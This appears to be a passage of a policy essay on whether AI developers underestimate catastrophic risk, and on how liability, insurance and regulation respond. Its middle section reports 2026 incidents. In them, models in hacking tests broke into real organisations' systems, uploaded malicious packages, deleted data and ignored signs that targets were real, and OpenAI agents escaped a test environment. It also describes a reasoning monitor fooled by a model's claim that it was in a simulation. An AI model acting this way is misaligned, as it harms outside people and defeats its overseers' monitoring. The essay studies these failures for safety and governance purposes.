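A leader's estimate of the risk from AI in general is also weak evidence of how risky they consider the model their company is about to release. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned", meaning that they mostly behave as their developers intend, but is very worried about future ones. Someone with these views could state a high probability of eventual disaster and still see little need for extra precautions this year.

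### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Anthropic has published several assessments of whether its own models could cause a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed them, so readers can compare a developer's estimate with an outsider's.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe, and called it "very low, but not fully negligible". METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low, citing the models' limited capabilities.

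In a February 2026 report, Anthropic again called the risk of a catastrophe from models that automate research and development very low. METR (2026) accepted the conclusion but not the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR found the survey too small and its questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

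Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher.

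METR's agreement is evidence against the claim that Anthropic grossly underestimates the present danger of its models. But the two could mean different probabilities by "low". If Anthropic means 1 in 1,000 and METR means 1 in 100, then λ, measured against METR's figure, is 0.1.

Their disagreement about why the risk is low may matter more. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing one, an attempt by that model, and a failure of the safeguards. With illustrative figures:

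| | Developer's estimate | Reviewer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is capable enough | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that a capable model makes the attempt | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that the safeguards then fail | 10% | 50% |
| Overall risk now | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Overall risk once a model is certainly capable enough | 0.5% | 5% |

The developer and the reviewer agree about today's risk. But if the reviewer is right, the developer's λ falls from 1 to 0.1 as its models improve, even if its beliefs about safeguards and alignment don't change. Safeguards can take years to develop, so a developer that waits until the two estimates of overall risk differ may start work on them too late.

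Capability is also becoming harder to measure. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. However, METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

The August report acknowledges some of this uncertainty. It lists as limitations that capabilities could change suddenly and that models may detect tests more often than Anthropic believes. It says that safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed.

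Anthropic and METR also disagreed about a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic sets this threshold itself and had updated it since the previous report. When precautions depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold, even a slight disagreement about its capabilities can lead to very different views of how much care the developer should take.

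METR's judgments are an imperfect standard of comparison. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave much more access but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Readers therefore can't check whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

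*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough, because some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. If METR shares some of the developers' assumptions, its agreement is weaker evidence that those assumptions are right.

This comparison also covers only one developer, Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but Anthropic has given outsiders unusually detailed claims to criticise. A developer that publishes less might be more optimistic than Anthropic but seem less so.

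### The 2026 testing incidents

Several accidents in 2026 showed how well developers' precautions worked. Developers test a model's hacking ability with *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the model must break into a simulated network and retrieve secret information. On July 30 Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It later found a fourth.

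In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explains that the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration by the partner that built the tests had left the models connected.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. |
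| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its user data and deleted records. |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. |

Anthropic had run these tests without the safeguards that normally stop its released models from hacking. This is standard practice because the tests are meant to show what a model can do, and it would have been reasonable if the isolation had worked. But a developer that is too optimistic about one precaution will undervalue the next, and can take too little care as a result. Suppose a developer thinks that isolation fails in one run in 100,000, when it actually fails in one in 1,000. The developer will undervalue a second safeguard, such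 as a monitor that blocks attacks as they happen, by a factor of 100.

In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The three incidents that Anthropic reported in July involved 6 of 141,006 runs. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the institute tested a single model on a single exercise, and that model behaved worse than others in Anthropic's later tests. But the gap is so large that keeping models offline was probably a major reason the second rate was so low.

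Anthropic says that its audits before release also gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It checked whether its current monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably, but a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true.

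The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another gap in coverage, which Anthropic disclosed in its August report. For eleven months, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons didn't run on contractors' conversations. Any estimate of how much such filters reduce risk has to account for the conversations they don't cover.

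Anthropic's first explanation of the hacking incidents was also too favourable. In July it described them as closer to operational failures and accepted the models' statements that they thought they were in a simulation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Anthropic also sent the US Congress a letter saying the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, and later walked it back. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

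How a company explains an accident affects which precautions it thinks are worth taking. If a misconfiguration is the whole problem, the company only needs to check its network settings. If the models tend to act recklessly, better isolation still helps, but the company also has to change how it trains them. A developer that settles too quickly on the first explanation will undervalue work on training, even if it knows exactly how many accidents have happened.

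Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say that an investigation by METR in August showed the incident was much worse than the first announcements had implied. They campaign against building such systems, so they have reason to stress this. Still, both companies' first accounts seem to have been too mild. Anthropic says it wanted to disclose its incidents quickly. Haste may explain why its first account was wrong, but not why the error made the incidents seem less serious. With only two cases, both companies could have erred in that direction by chance.

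Anthropic also did things that an optimistic or secretive company might have avoided. It widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. It published the Mythos 5 transcript and publicly criticised its own July account. In a simulated version of the exercise, two newer models took harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic called that rate concerning, though it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

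### When developers held models back

Developers sometimes err on the side of caution. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages, and when it published the full model that November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

A more recent case is harder to judge. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic may therefore have been right about the danger from the model's ability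 to exploit flaws but overestimated the danger from its ability to find them.

In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei lists the delay of Mythos and strict filters on biology among the safety measures that were very costly to the company. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training after the incidents. These decisions would be hard to explain if the companies thought their models were harmless.

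A more cynical explanation is that a warning about a dangerous model also advertises a powerful one. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports an analyst's joke that Anthropic was boasting of hacking more companies than OpenAI had. Mowshowitz doesn't think the costly measures were schemes, but he thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to act in several cases. A decision to hold a model back is therefore imperfect evidence of what the company believes.

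These cases also mostly involve hacking and biological weapons, where a developer can test whether a model helps with a particular task. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A developer might perceive nearly all of the risk from hacking but only a fraction of the risk of losing control of a model, just as NASA judged its software risks well and its booster risks badly.

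### Commercial pressure on judgments of risk

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticizes Anthropic for computing deals worth $500 billion, among other things. He also objects that its revised safety policy drops its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei replies that the deals are ordinary business and that the policy needed to be flexible. He defends Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises standards for the whole industry, and says this works far better if the company is at the frontier.

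If Amodei is right that leading the field helps safety, then delay does some harm to safety, and a developer should weigh that harm. But the same belief makes commercial success and safety seem to require the same decisions, so a company that holds it will rarely notice a conflict between them.

Racing can also reduce care without any optimism. Suppose the $3 million safety test that prevents $5 million of expected harm also delays a release and sends $4 million of profit to a rival. The developer compares a $7 million cost with a $5 million benefit and skips the test, even with λ = 1. The test is still worth running for society, because the rival gains the $4 million that the developer loses.

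A race may also distort the estimate, since people find it easier to believe that a risk is small when a large estimate would be expensive. Cotra notes that outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but have less to gain from speed than company employees do. Share prices may add to this pressure. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press. An alarming safety finding that reduced the share price by 1% would have cost shareholders more than $17 billion. They would lose far more in a disaster, but the disaster may never happen, while the loss from a lower share price is immediate and certain.

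How a company treats employees who raise concerns could also affect its estimate of the risks. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

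The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak wrote that the reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He added that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

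The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. The researchers also feared that what OpenAI said about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues react to what they think happened. Suppose managers judge risk by the number of warnings they receive. If half the warnings stop and the managers don't realise it, λ falls to 0.5, although nobody at the company has become more optimistic by temperament.

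There is some evidence that people at Anthropic disagree openly. A document in which evhub expresses worry circulated inside the company before publication, and evhub thanks several senior staff in the acknowledgements. But this is only one document, and Anthropic was content to see it published, so we can't tell from it what happens to less welcome ones.

### Why the estimates are hard to score

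No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind being estimated, so there is no record of such accidents to check the estimates against. Suppose a developer puts the annual risk at 0.1% and a critic puts it at 1%. Three years without a catastrophe are 99.7% likely if the developer is right and 97% likely if the critic is right, so they are weak evidence for either estimate. It would take about 330 such years for the evidence to favour the developer's estimate by 20 to 1, and the models would be very different long before then.

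Forecasts of smaller failures are easier to check because these failures are more frequent. A developer could publish how often it expects its monitors to miss an attack that testers have planted, or how often a supposedly isolated test will have internet access. Outsiders could compare those forecasts with the results within months. The forecasts would also show what the developer believes about particular precautions. But according to Cotra, companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove.

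Even a forecast that proved too low wouldn't show whether the developer had believed it. Anthropic gave METR examples that made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested, but left them out of the public version of its August report. It may have done so to protect confidential information or to look better, but not because it was unaware of them. Anthropic's July account of the hacking incidents looks more like a sincere mistake, since the company later published the evidence against it. A developer may also avoid forming an estimate, because a written one could help someone sue it.

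Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate the four hacking incidents could help separate these explanations. It runs for an initial eight weeks and allows employees to share confidential information. The investigation mainly concerns why the models behaved as they did, but METR could also ask the staff who ran the tests how likely they had thought it was that a model could reach the internet.

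## What the models predict for frontier AI developers

Nobody has measured λ for any frontier AI developer, so the accident models can predict only what would follow if a developer were optimistic in a particular way. Two features of the industry also affect the predictions. An accident could do more harm than the developer could pay for, and courts and regulators have to get most of their evidence about the risk from the developers.

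### Harm beyond what a developer can pay

Take a proportional optimist, which perceives a fraction λ of the true risk, and suppose it can pay at most A towards a harm of h. With p(x) = 1/(1 + x), due care under negligence costs √h − 1. A developer that ignores the standard expects to spend 2√(λA) − 1 on care and damages together. It therefore takes due care only if

λ × A/h ≥ 1/4

The table shows the result for h = 100.

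| Developer | λ | Can pay | Care under strict liability | Care under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and solvent | 1 | 100 | 9 | 9 |
| Optimistic only | 0.4 | 100 | 5.3 | 9 |
| Short of assets only | 1 | 40 | 5.3 | 9 |
| Both | 0.4 | 40 | 3 | 3 |

A developer with only one of the two problems still meets a negligence standard that it knows in advance, but a developer with both ignores the standard and takes a third of the care it should.

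A damages multiplier doesn't help here, because a developer that owns only 40 loses 40 whatever the court awards.

Other kinds of optimism combine differently with a shortage of assets. Under strict liability, a developer that underestimates the risk by a small constant amount takes the same care as an accurate developer with the same assets. A precaution-optimist, which thinks enough care would prevent every accident, takes too much care, and a shortage of assets can offset this. In the earlier example, it took care of 7 when 5 was right. If it can pay only 56 of the 100 in damages, it takes care of 5.

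How much frontier developers could pay is uncertain. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, took $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. On mid-2025 finances, Trout thought that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily pay that much themselves, but that most AI start-ups couldn't. Those figures are out of date, as Anthropic's trillion-dollar stock market value shows. But a share price isn't money in the bank, and it would probably collapse after a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer could really pay $200 billion:

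| Harm | Smallest λ at which it takes due care under negligence |
|---|---|
| $200 billion or less | 0.25 |
| $400 billion | 0.5 |
| $800 billion | 1 |
| More than $800 billion | None |

For the largest harms, then, even a perfectly accurate developer would ignore the standard, and optimism isn't needed to explain why liability fails.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, still prefers negligence to strict liability for harms on this scale. A strictly liable developer that would go bankrupt after either a $1 trillion accident or a $5 trillion one has no reason to prefer the smaller. Under negligence, a developer that took extra care might persuade a jury that it wasn't at fault and so avoid bankruptcy.

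Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The last column here follows from those figures.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Expected liability if a court holds it responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
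| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but a strictly liable developer chooses the basic one, at a total cost of $60 million. If a court treats the advanced regime as due care, an accurate developer adopts it, because doing so reduces its total cost to $50 million. So negligence helps, as Ramakrishnan says, but a proportional optimist makes the same choice only if λ is at least 0.8.

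The figures don't support Ramakrishnan's further claim that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime. Moving up from the basic regime costs another $190 million and can save at most $50 million in liability. Even if the negligence standard required the comprehensive regime, adopting it would be worthwhile only if λ times the developer's assets reached $30 billion. An accurate developer (λ = 1) would therefore need $30 billion in assets, and one with λ = 0.25 would need $120 billion. Some of today's developers may have that much, so the argument works better for them than for the company in the example.

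### Deciding whether to release a model at all

Suppose releasing a model would be worth $10 billion to its developer. Even with the best available safeguards, the release carries a 2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $20 billion. If nobody else benefits, the developer shouldn't release the model.

Under strict liability, a developer that estimates the risk accurately and could pay damages in full would not release the model. A developer with λ = 0.25 would release it, because it expects to pay only $5 billion. An accurate developer that could pay at most $400 billion would also release it, because it expects to lose only $8 billion. A developer that underestimates the risk by a constant 1.5 percentage points would release it too, even though it may have chosen exactly the right safeguards.

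In the usual economic account of negligence, all of these developers release the model because they took due care and so owe nothing. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who favours strict liability, makes this objection to negligence in a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes. Weil argues that some failures come from behaviour nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent, so a court can't name a precaution the developer should have taken.

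Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the release itself negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too dangerous for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also doubts that a jury would sympathise with a developer that said its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to prevent, and has found no developer that has tried this defence.

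If courts treat a reckless release as negligence, the developer expects to pay for the whole risk, as it would under strict liability. The optimist with λ = 0.25 would still release, because it compares a $10 billion gain with an expected payment of $5 billion.

The prediction that optimists release too much also depends on the benefits to other people. Suppose the model would bring others $15 billion in benefits that the developer can't charge for. The release is then worth $25 billion in total and should go ahead. An accurate, strictly liable developer refuses because it counts only its own $10 billion. The optimist makes the right decision and releases the model, but only because it underestimates the expected harm. Benefits of this kind are Ramakrishnan's main reason for opposing strict liability. Weil would rather pay developers for such benefits through grants, prizes and tax credits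 than excuse them from paying for harm.

### Setting due care from the developers' own evidence

A negligence rule does little to counter developers' optimism if courts rely on the industry's own estimate of the risk, which could easily happen with frontier AI. Many of the organisations that test frontier models for dangerous capabilities recruit from the developers and need their permission to access the models. Ramakrishnan expects injured people to have trouble finding independent experts for this reason. Developers can also cite their own tests in their defence. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that it had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI answered that the model had undergone thorough testing, including on mental health, and had passed.

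Ramakrishnan proposes a *malfunction doctrine* to make such cases easier to bring. If a model does something clearly unacceptable, such as encouraging a user to kill himself, the injured party could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it took reasonable care.

Under the doctrine, a plaintiff doesn't have to estimate the risk, but the developer's estimate matters more. The harder it is for a careful developer to defend itself, the more closely negligence resembles strict liability. If a malfunction always led to damages, the optimist with enough assets in the first table would lower its care from 9, its level under negligence, to 5.3, its level under strict liability. Ramakrishnan also wants careful developers to keep some chance of winning, but for a different reason, which is to preserve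 their incentive to take care when they couldn't pay damages in full.

### Weil's answer to optimistic developers

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) warn in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that, under liability alone, the companies most eager to release models may be those that judge their own models safest, "however irrationally". They consider this a strong reason to require certain precautions of every company that develops sufficiently powerful models, whatever the company thinks of the risk.

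They give tort law (the law under which people sue for injuries) a useful but secondary role. It can fill the gap until regulators act, and afterwards it can encourage developers to do more than regulation requires. But cases take years, most settle without setting a precedent, and a victim may never discover that an AI system was involved.

Weil's (2024) reply, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, puts liability first and uses regulation to fill the gaps. He starts with strict liability, which he thinks would push developers to look for new safety methods. A negligence standard would only push them to adopt established ones. But proportional optimism weakens the incentive to look for new methods, because a developer that perceives a quarter of the actual risk also sees only a quarter of the value in a method that would remove it.

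Weil's second proposal deals with harms too large for anyone to pay. If an accident does limited harm but could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer should pay *punitive damages*, which go beyond the victims' losses, for the catastrophe it risked. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Each of the 100 victims therefore receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation for their own losses.

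The award creates the right incentive only if it also accounts for how rarely near misses occur. If only 5% of such deployments end in one, a developer facing a $2 billion award expects to pay $100 million. For the developer to expect to pay the full $2 billion, the award would have to be $40 billion, which a small developer couldn't pay either.

Near-miss damages work better against some kinds of optimism than others:

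- A developer that ignores probabilities below 1% gives no thought to a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. It does notice a 5% chance of a near miss, so moving the penalty there restores an incentive that it had lost.
- A proportional optimist with λ = 0.25 perceives a quarter of the chance of a near miss, and so expects to pay $500 million instead of $2 billion. If it also assumes that the jury will share its low estimate of the catastrophe, it expects an award of $10 billion instead of $40 billion, and the figure drops to $125 million.

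The method also faces legal obstacles. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards that are many times the harm done. In the drug-trial example, the award is 200 times the harm. Weil thinks that either state courts or legislatures could change the malice-or-recklessness requirement. He accepts that the method fails if near misses are unlikely, or if the cheapest way to prevent them does little to prevent catastrophes.

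A developer that doesn't believe in the danger might ignore the threat of liability. Daniel Filan raised this objection with Gabriel Weil in an April 2024 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. Weil called it a fair criticism of liability on its own. He cited Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, didn't take the risk of human extinction seriously.

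He proposes compulsory insurance. A regulator would estimate how much harm a model could cause, and the developer would have to buy cover for that amount before releasing the model. An insurer loses money if it underestimates risk, so it should be more cautious than the developer. Even if the developer still believed the model was safe, its premium would be based on the insurer's estimate of the risk.

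### When an insurer's estimate replaces the developer's

This is the best reply that a supporter of liability can give to the argument from optimism, and it works up to the limit of the policy. Let the insurer cover the first L of any harm and perceive a share μ of the risk. If the premium tracks the developer's care, the developer minimises

x + p(x)[μL + λ · min(h − L, A)]

The insurer's estimate governs the first part of the bracket and the developer's estimate still governs the second. Suppose that the insurer is accurate (μ = 1) and the developer has λ = 0.25 and can pay $200 billion. For a $10 billion harm, full cover raises the amount that influences its care from $2.5 billion to $10 billion, which corrects its optimism completely. For a $1 trillion harm, the effect depends on the size of the policy:

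| Insurance cover | Amount that influences the developer's care | As a share of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 billion | 5% |
| $2 billion | $52 billion | 5.2% |
| $10 billion | $60 billion | 6% |
| $100 billion | $150 billion | 15% |
| $200 billion | $250 billion | 25% |

Weil told AXRP that insurance policies usually topped out at about $10 billion, though he hoped to find out whether insurers could cover much more. A policy of that size would barely change the incentive to prevent a trillion-dollar catastrophe. At the 25% in the last row, the developer would be only just willing to meet a negligence standard.

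Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, gives several reasons to trust insurers' judgment. Insurers are used to pricing risk, and those that have survived tend to charge more when they are uncertain. Regulators also test whether insurers could withstand disasters. European insurers, for instance, must hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% probability. This requirement may be weaker evidence of good judgment about the rarest catastrophes, because an insurer can meet a one-in-200 test without thinking much about a one-in-1,000 event.

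In Trout's case studies, insurers priced the risk of nuclear accidents fairly well, and life insurers did the same for pandemics. But insurers were badly unprepared for the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the business closures during COVID-19, which they hadn't considered. An insurer therefore helps a developer that underestimates a known danger, but may not help one that has never thought of the danger, because the insurer may not have thought of it either.

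The premium also has to depend on what the developer does. If the insurer charges the same whatever precautions the developer takes, a fully insured developer has no financial reason to take any, and will be less careful than an uninsured optimist. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Trout concedes that insurers may at first have to price AI risk by crude measures such as the size of a company's operations. Such pricing could still discourage an optimistic developer from releasing too much, since its premium would rise as its operations grew. To make the developer more careful, the insurer would have to require particular precautions, much as cyber insurers often refuse to cover companies that don't use multi-factor authentication.

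For these reasons Trout thinks the design of the mandate matters a great deal. Trout would require only the few developers at the frontier to insure, for at least about $2 billion each, against named catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Developers couldn't meet this requirement with *captives*, insurance companies that they own themselves. In Trout's view, a law that made many AI companies buy modest cover for all sorts of harm would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could and the richest developers would use captives.

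Weil is more lenient here, because he would let a developer insure itself if investors gave it enough capital. That would solve the problem of inability to pay, but the developer would again be relying on its own estimate of the risk. Investors might not correct that estimate, since those most willing to provide the capital may share the developer's optimism.

Insurers may be unwilling to sell the cover that Trout wants developers to buy. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6 to 10% of the policy's limit, but cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. At 10%, cover of $2 billion would cost $200 million a year. A developer that put the annual chance of a claim at 1% would consider this ten times too expensive, so it wouldn't buy the policy voluntarily.

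Trout prefers a *mutual*, an insurer that the developers would own together. American nuclear operators set one up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, linked it to an industry body that inspects plants, and greatly improved their safety. A mutual of AI developers could draw on engineers who understand the models, and could stop the most optimistic member from relying on its own estimate of the risk. But if all the members underestimate the risk in the same way, their mutual will underestimate it too. Trout's alternative is to force ordinary insurers to share the risk, which would probably cost more and lead to less research but wouldn't have that weakness.

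### How liability can keep a developer optimistic

The models so far assume that the developer's estimate of the risk is fixed. Ramakrishnan argues that liability can also affect this estimate, by discouraging a developer from finding out how dangerous its AI models are. A written record of a risk helps victims prove what caused their injuries. It also shows that the developer knew about the risk, which can lead to punitive damages.

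In the earlier example, a $2 million test could reveal a defect that creates $20 million of expected liability and costs $8 million to repair. Now suppose that finding the defect also adds K to what the developer will pay in lawsuits over older models that have the same defect. If the developer puts the chance of a defect at d, it expects to pay 20d without the test and 2 + 8d + Kd with it, in millions of dollars. It therefore runs the test only if

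K < 12 − 2/d

A developer that correctly puts the chance at 50% will run the test unless K is $8 million or more. An optimistic developer that puts it at 25% won't run the test if K is $4 million or more. One that puts it below about 17% wouldn't run the test even if K were zero. The more optimistic a developer is, the less legal risk it takes to deter it from testing, and without the test it has no reason to revise its estimate.

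A developer in this position can be sincere, since it has found no evidence of danger to conceal. Over time it may also test mainly where it expects good results, which makes its models look safer than they are. An outsider who later read its internal documents would find a low estimate of the risk and no sign of bad faith.

In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues, including Ramakrishnan, suggested that strict liability might remove this incentive for some risks, because victims would not need to prove carelessness. By 2026 Ramakrishnan thought strict liability would at most reduce the incentive. Evidence of what a developer knew can still increase damages under strict liability, and evidence that its model caused the harm becomes even more valuable to victims.

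One of Ramakrishnan's examples is a developer deciding whether to publish its model's *weights*, the numbers needed to run the model independently. If a criminal uses a published copy in an attack, the victims will struggle to show which model was involved. This gives the developer a reason to choose the riskier kind of release under either rule, but under negligence a court might also find that choice careless.

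Ramakrishnan considers penalties, including personal liability for directors, for developers that fail to investigate harms or hire independent auditors. These penalties would apply only after someone had won a lawsuit, so a developer that underestimated the chance of an accident would also underestimate the chance of facing them. A legal duty to investigate, backed by inspections, wouldn't have this drawback, and Ramakrishnan concludes that such duties are necessary. His position has changed since a 2024 newspaper article, in which he thought it might be too early for detailed safety rules because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged.

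### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AI developers should face less liability. He compares AI to electricity and the telephone network, whose providers aren't liable when customers use their services to commit crimes. Intelligence has so many uses, he argues, that a developer liable for every foreseeable misuse would be liable for almost anything. Under his proposal, developers would still be liable for their own accidents, such as a model escaping from a test and defrauding people.

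Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that chose to join and met the standards couldn't be sued over misuse by its customers unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

For a proportional optimist, this offer works much like a negligence rule. Suppose the harm is 100, the certifier requires care of 9, and a developer outside the scheme would be strictly liable. Joining costs 9. The developer expects staying out to cost 20√λ − 1, so it joins only if λ is at least a quarter. The most optimistic developers stay out because they don't expect to need the protection. The scheme's advantage over an ordinary negligence rule is that developers learn the standard before an accident instead of at trial.

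Ball wants several certifiers to compete, so that they try out different methods and keep their costs down. But an optimistic developer would prefer a certifier that shared its view of the risk, so the most lenient certifier could attract the least careful developers even without corruption. As a safeguard, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and all its clients would then lose their protection. This gives developers a reason to avoid a certifier with a bad reputation, but only if they expect the commission to notice the negligence, which again may depend on an accident.

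Like any shield from liability, the protection would also remove a certified developer's financial reason to consider misuse when deciding how widely to release a model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan disagree about lawsuits but agree that better information is needed. In a joint 2025 essay, they call reducing uncertainty about the risks one of the main tasks of AI regulation, and perhaps the most important.

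### What current law relies on

The main American safety statutes require developers to disclose their own risk estimates. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, using thresholds they set themselves. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

SB 53's fines, of up to $1 million per violation, don't depend on an accident, so a developer that underestimates the chance of one can still be fined for a violation. But the state enforces the developer's own plan. If an optimistic developer thinks a care level of 4 is enough when the right level is 9, the law holds it to 4. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, so the ban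 applies to concealment but not to honest, reasonable optimism.

New York's RAISE Act, in the form the governor agreed to in December 2025, is similar and takes effect in January 2027. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee developers. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have let the state replace the developer's estimate of the risk with its own, but the final agreement dropped it.

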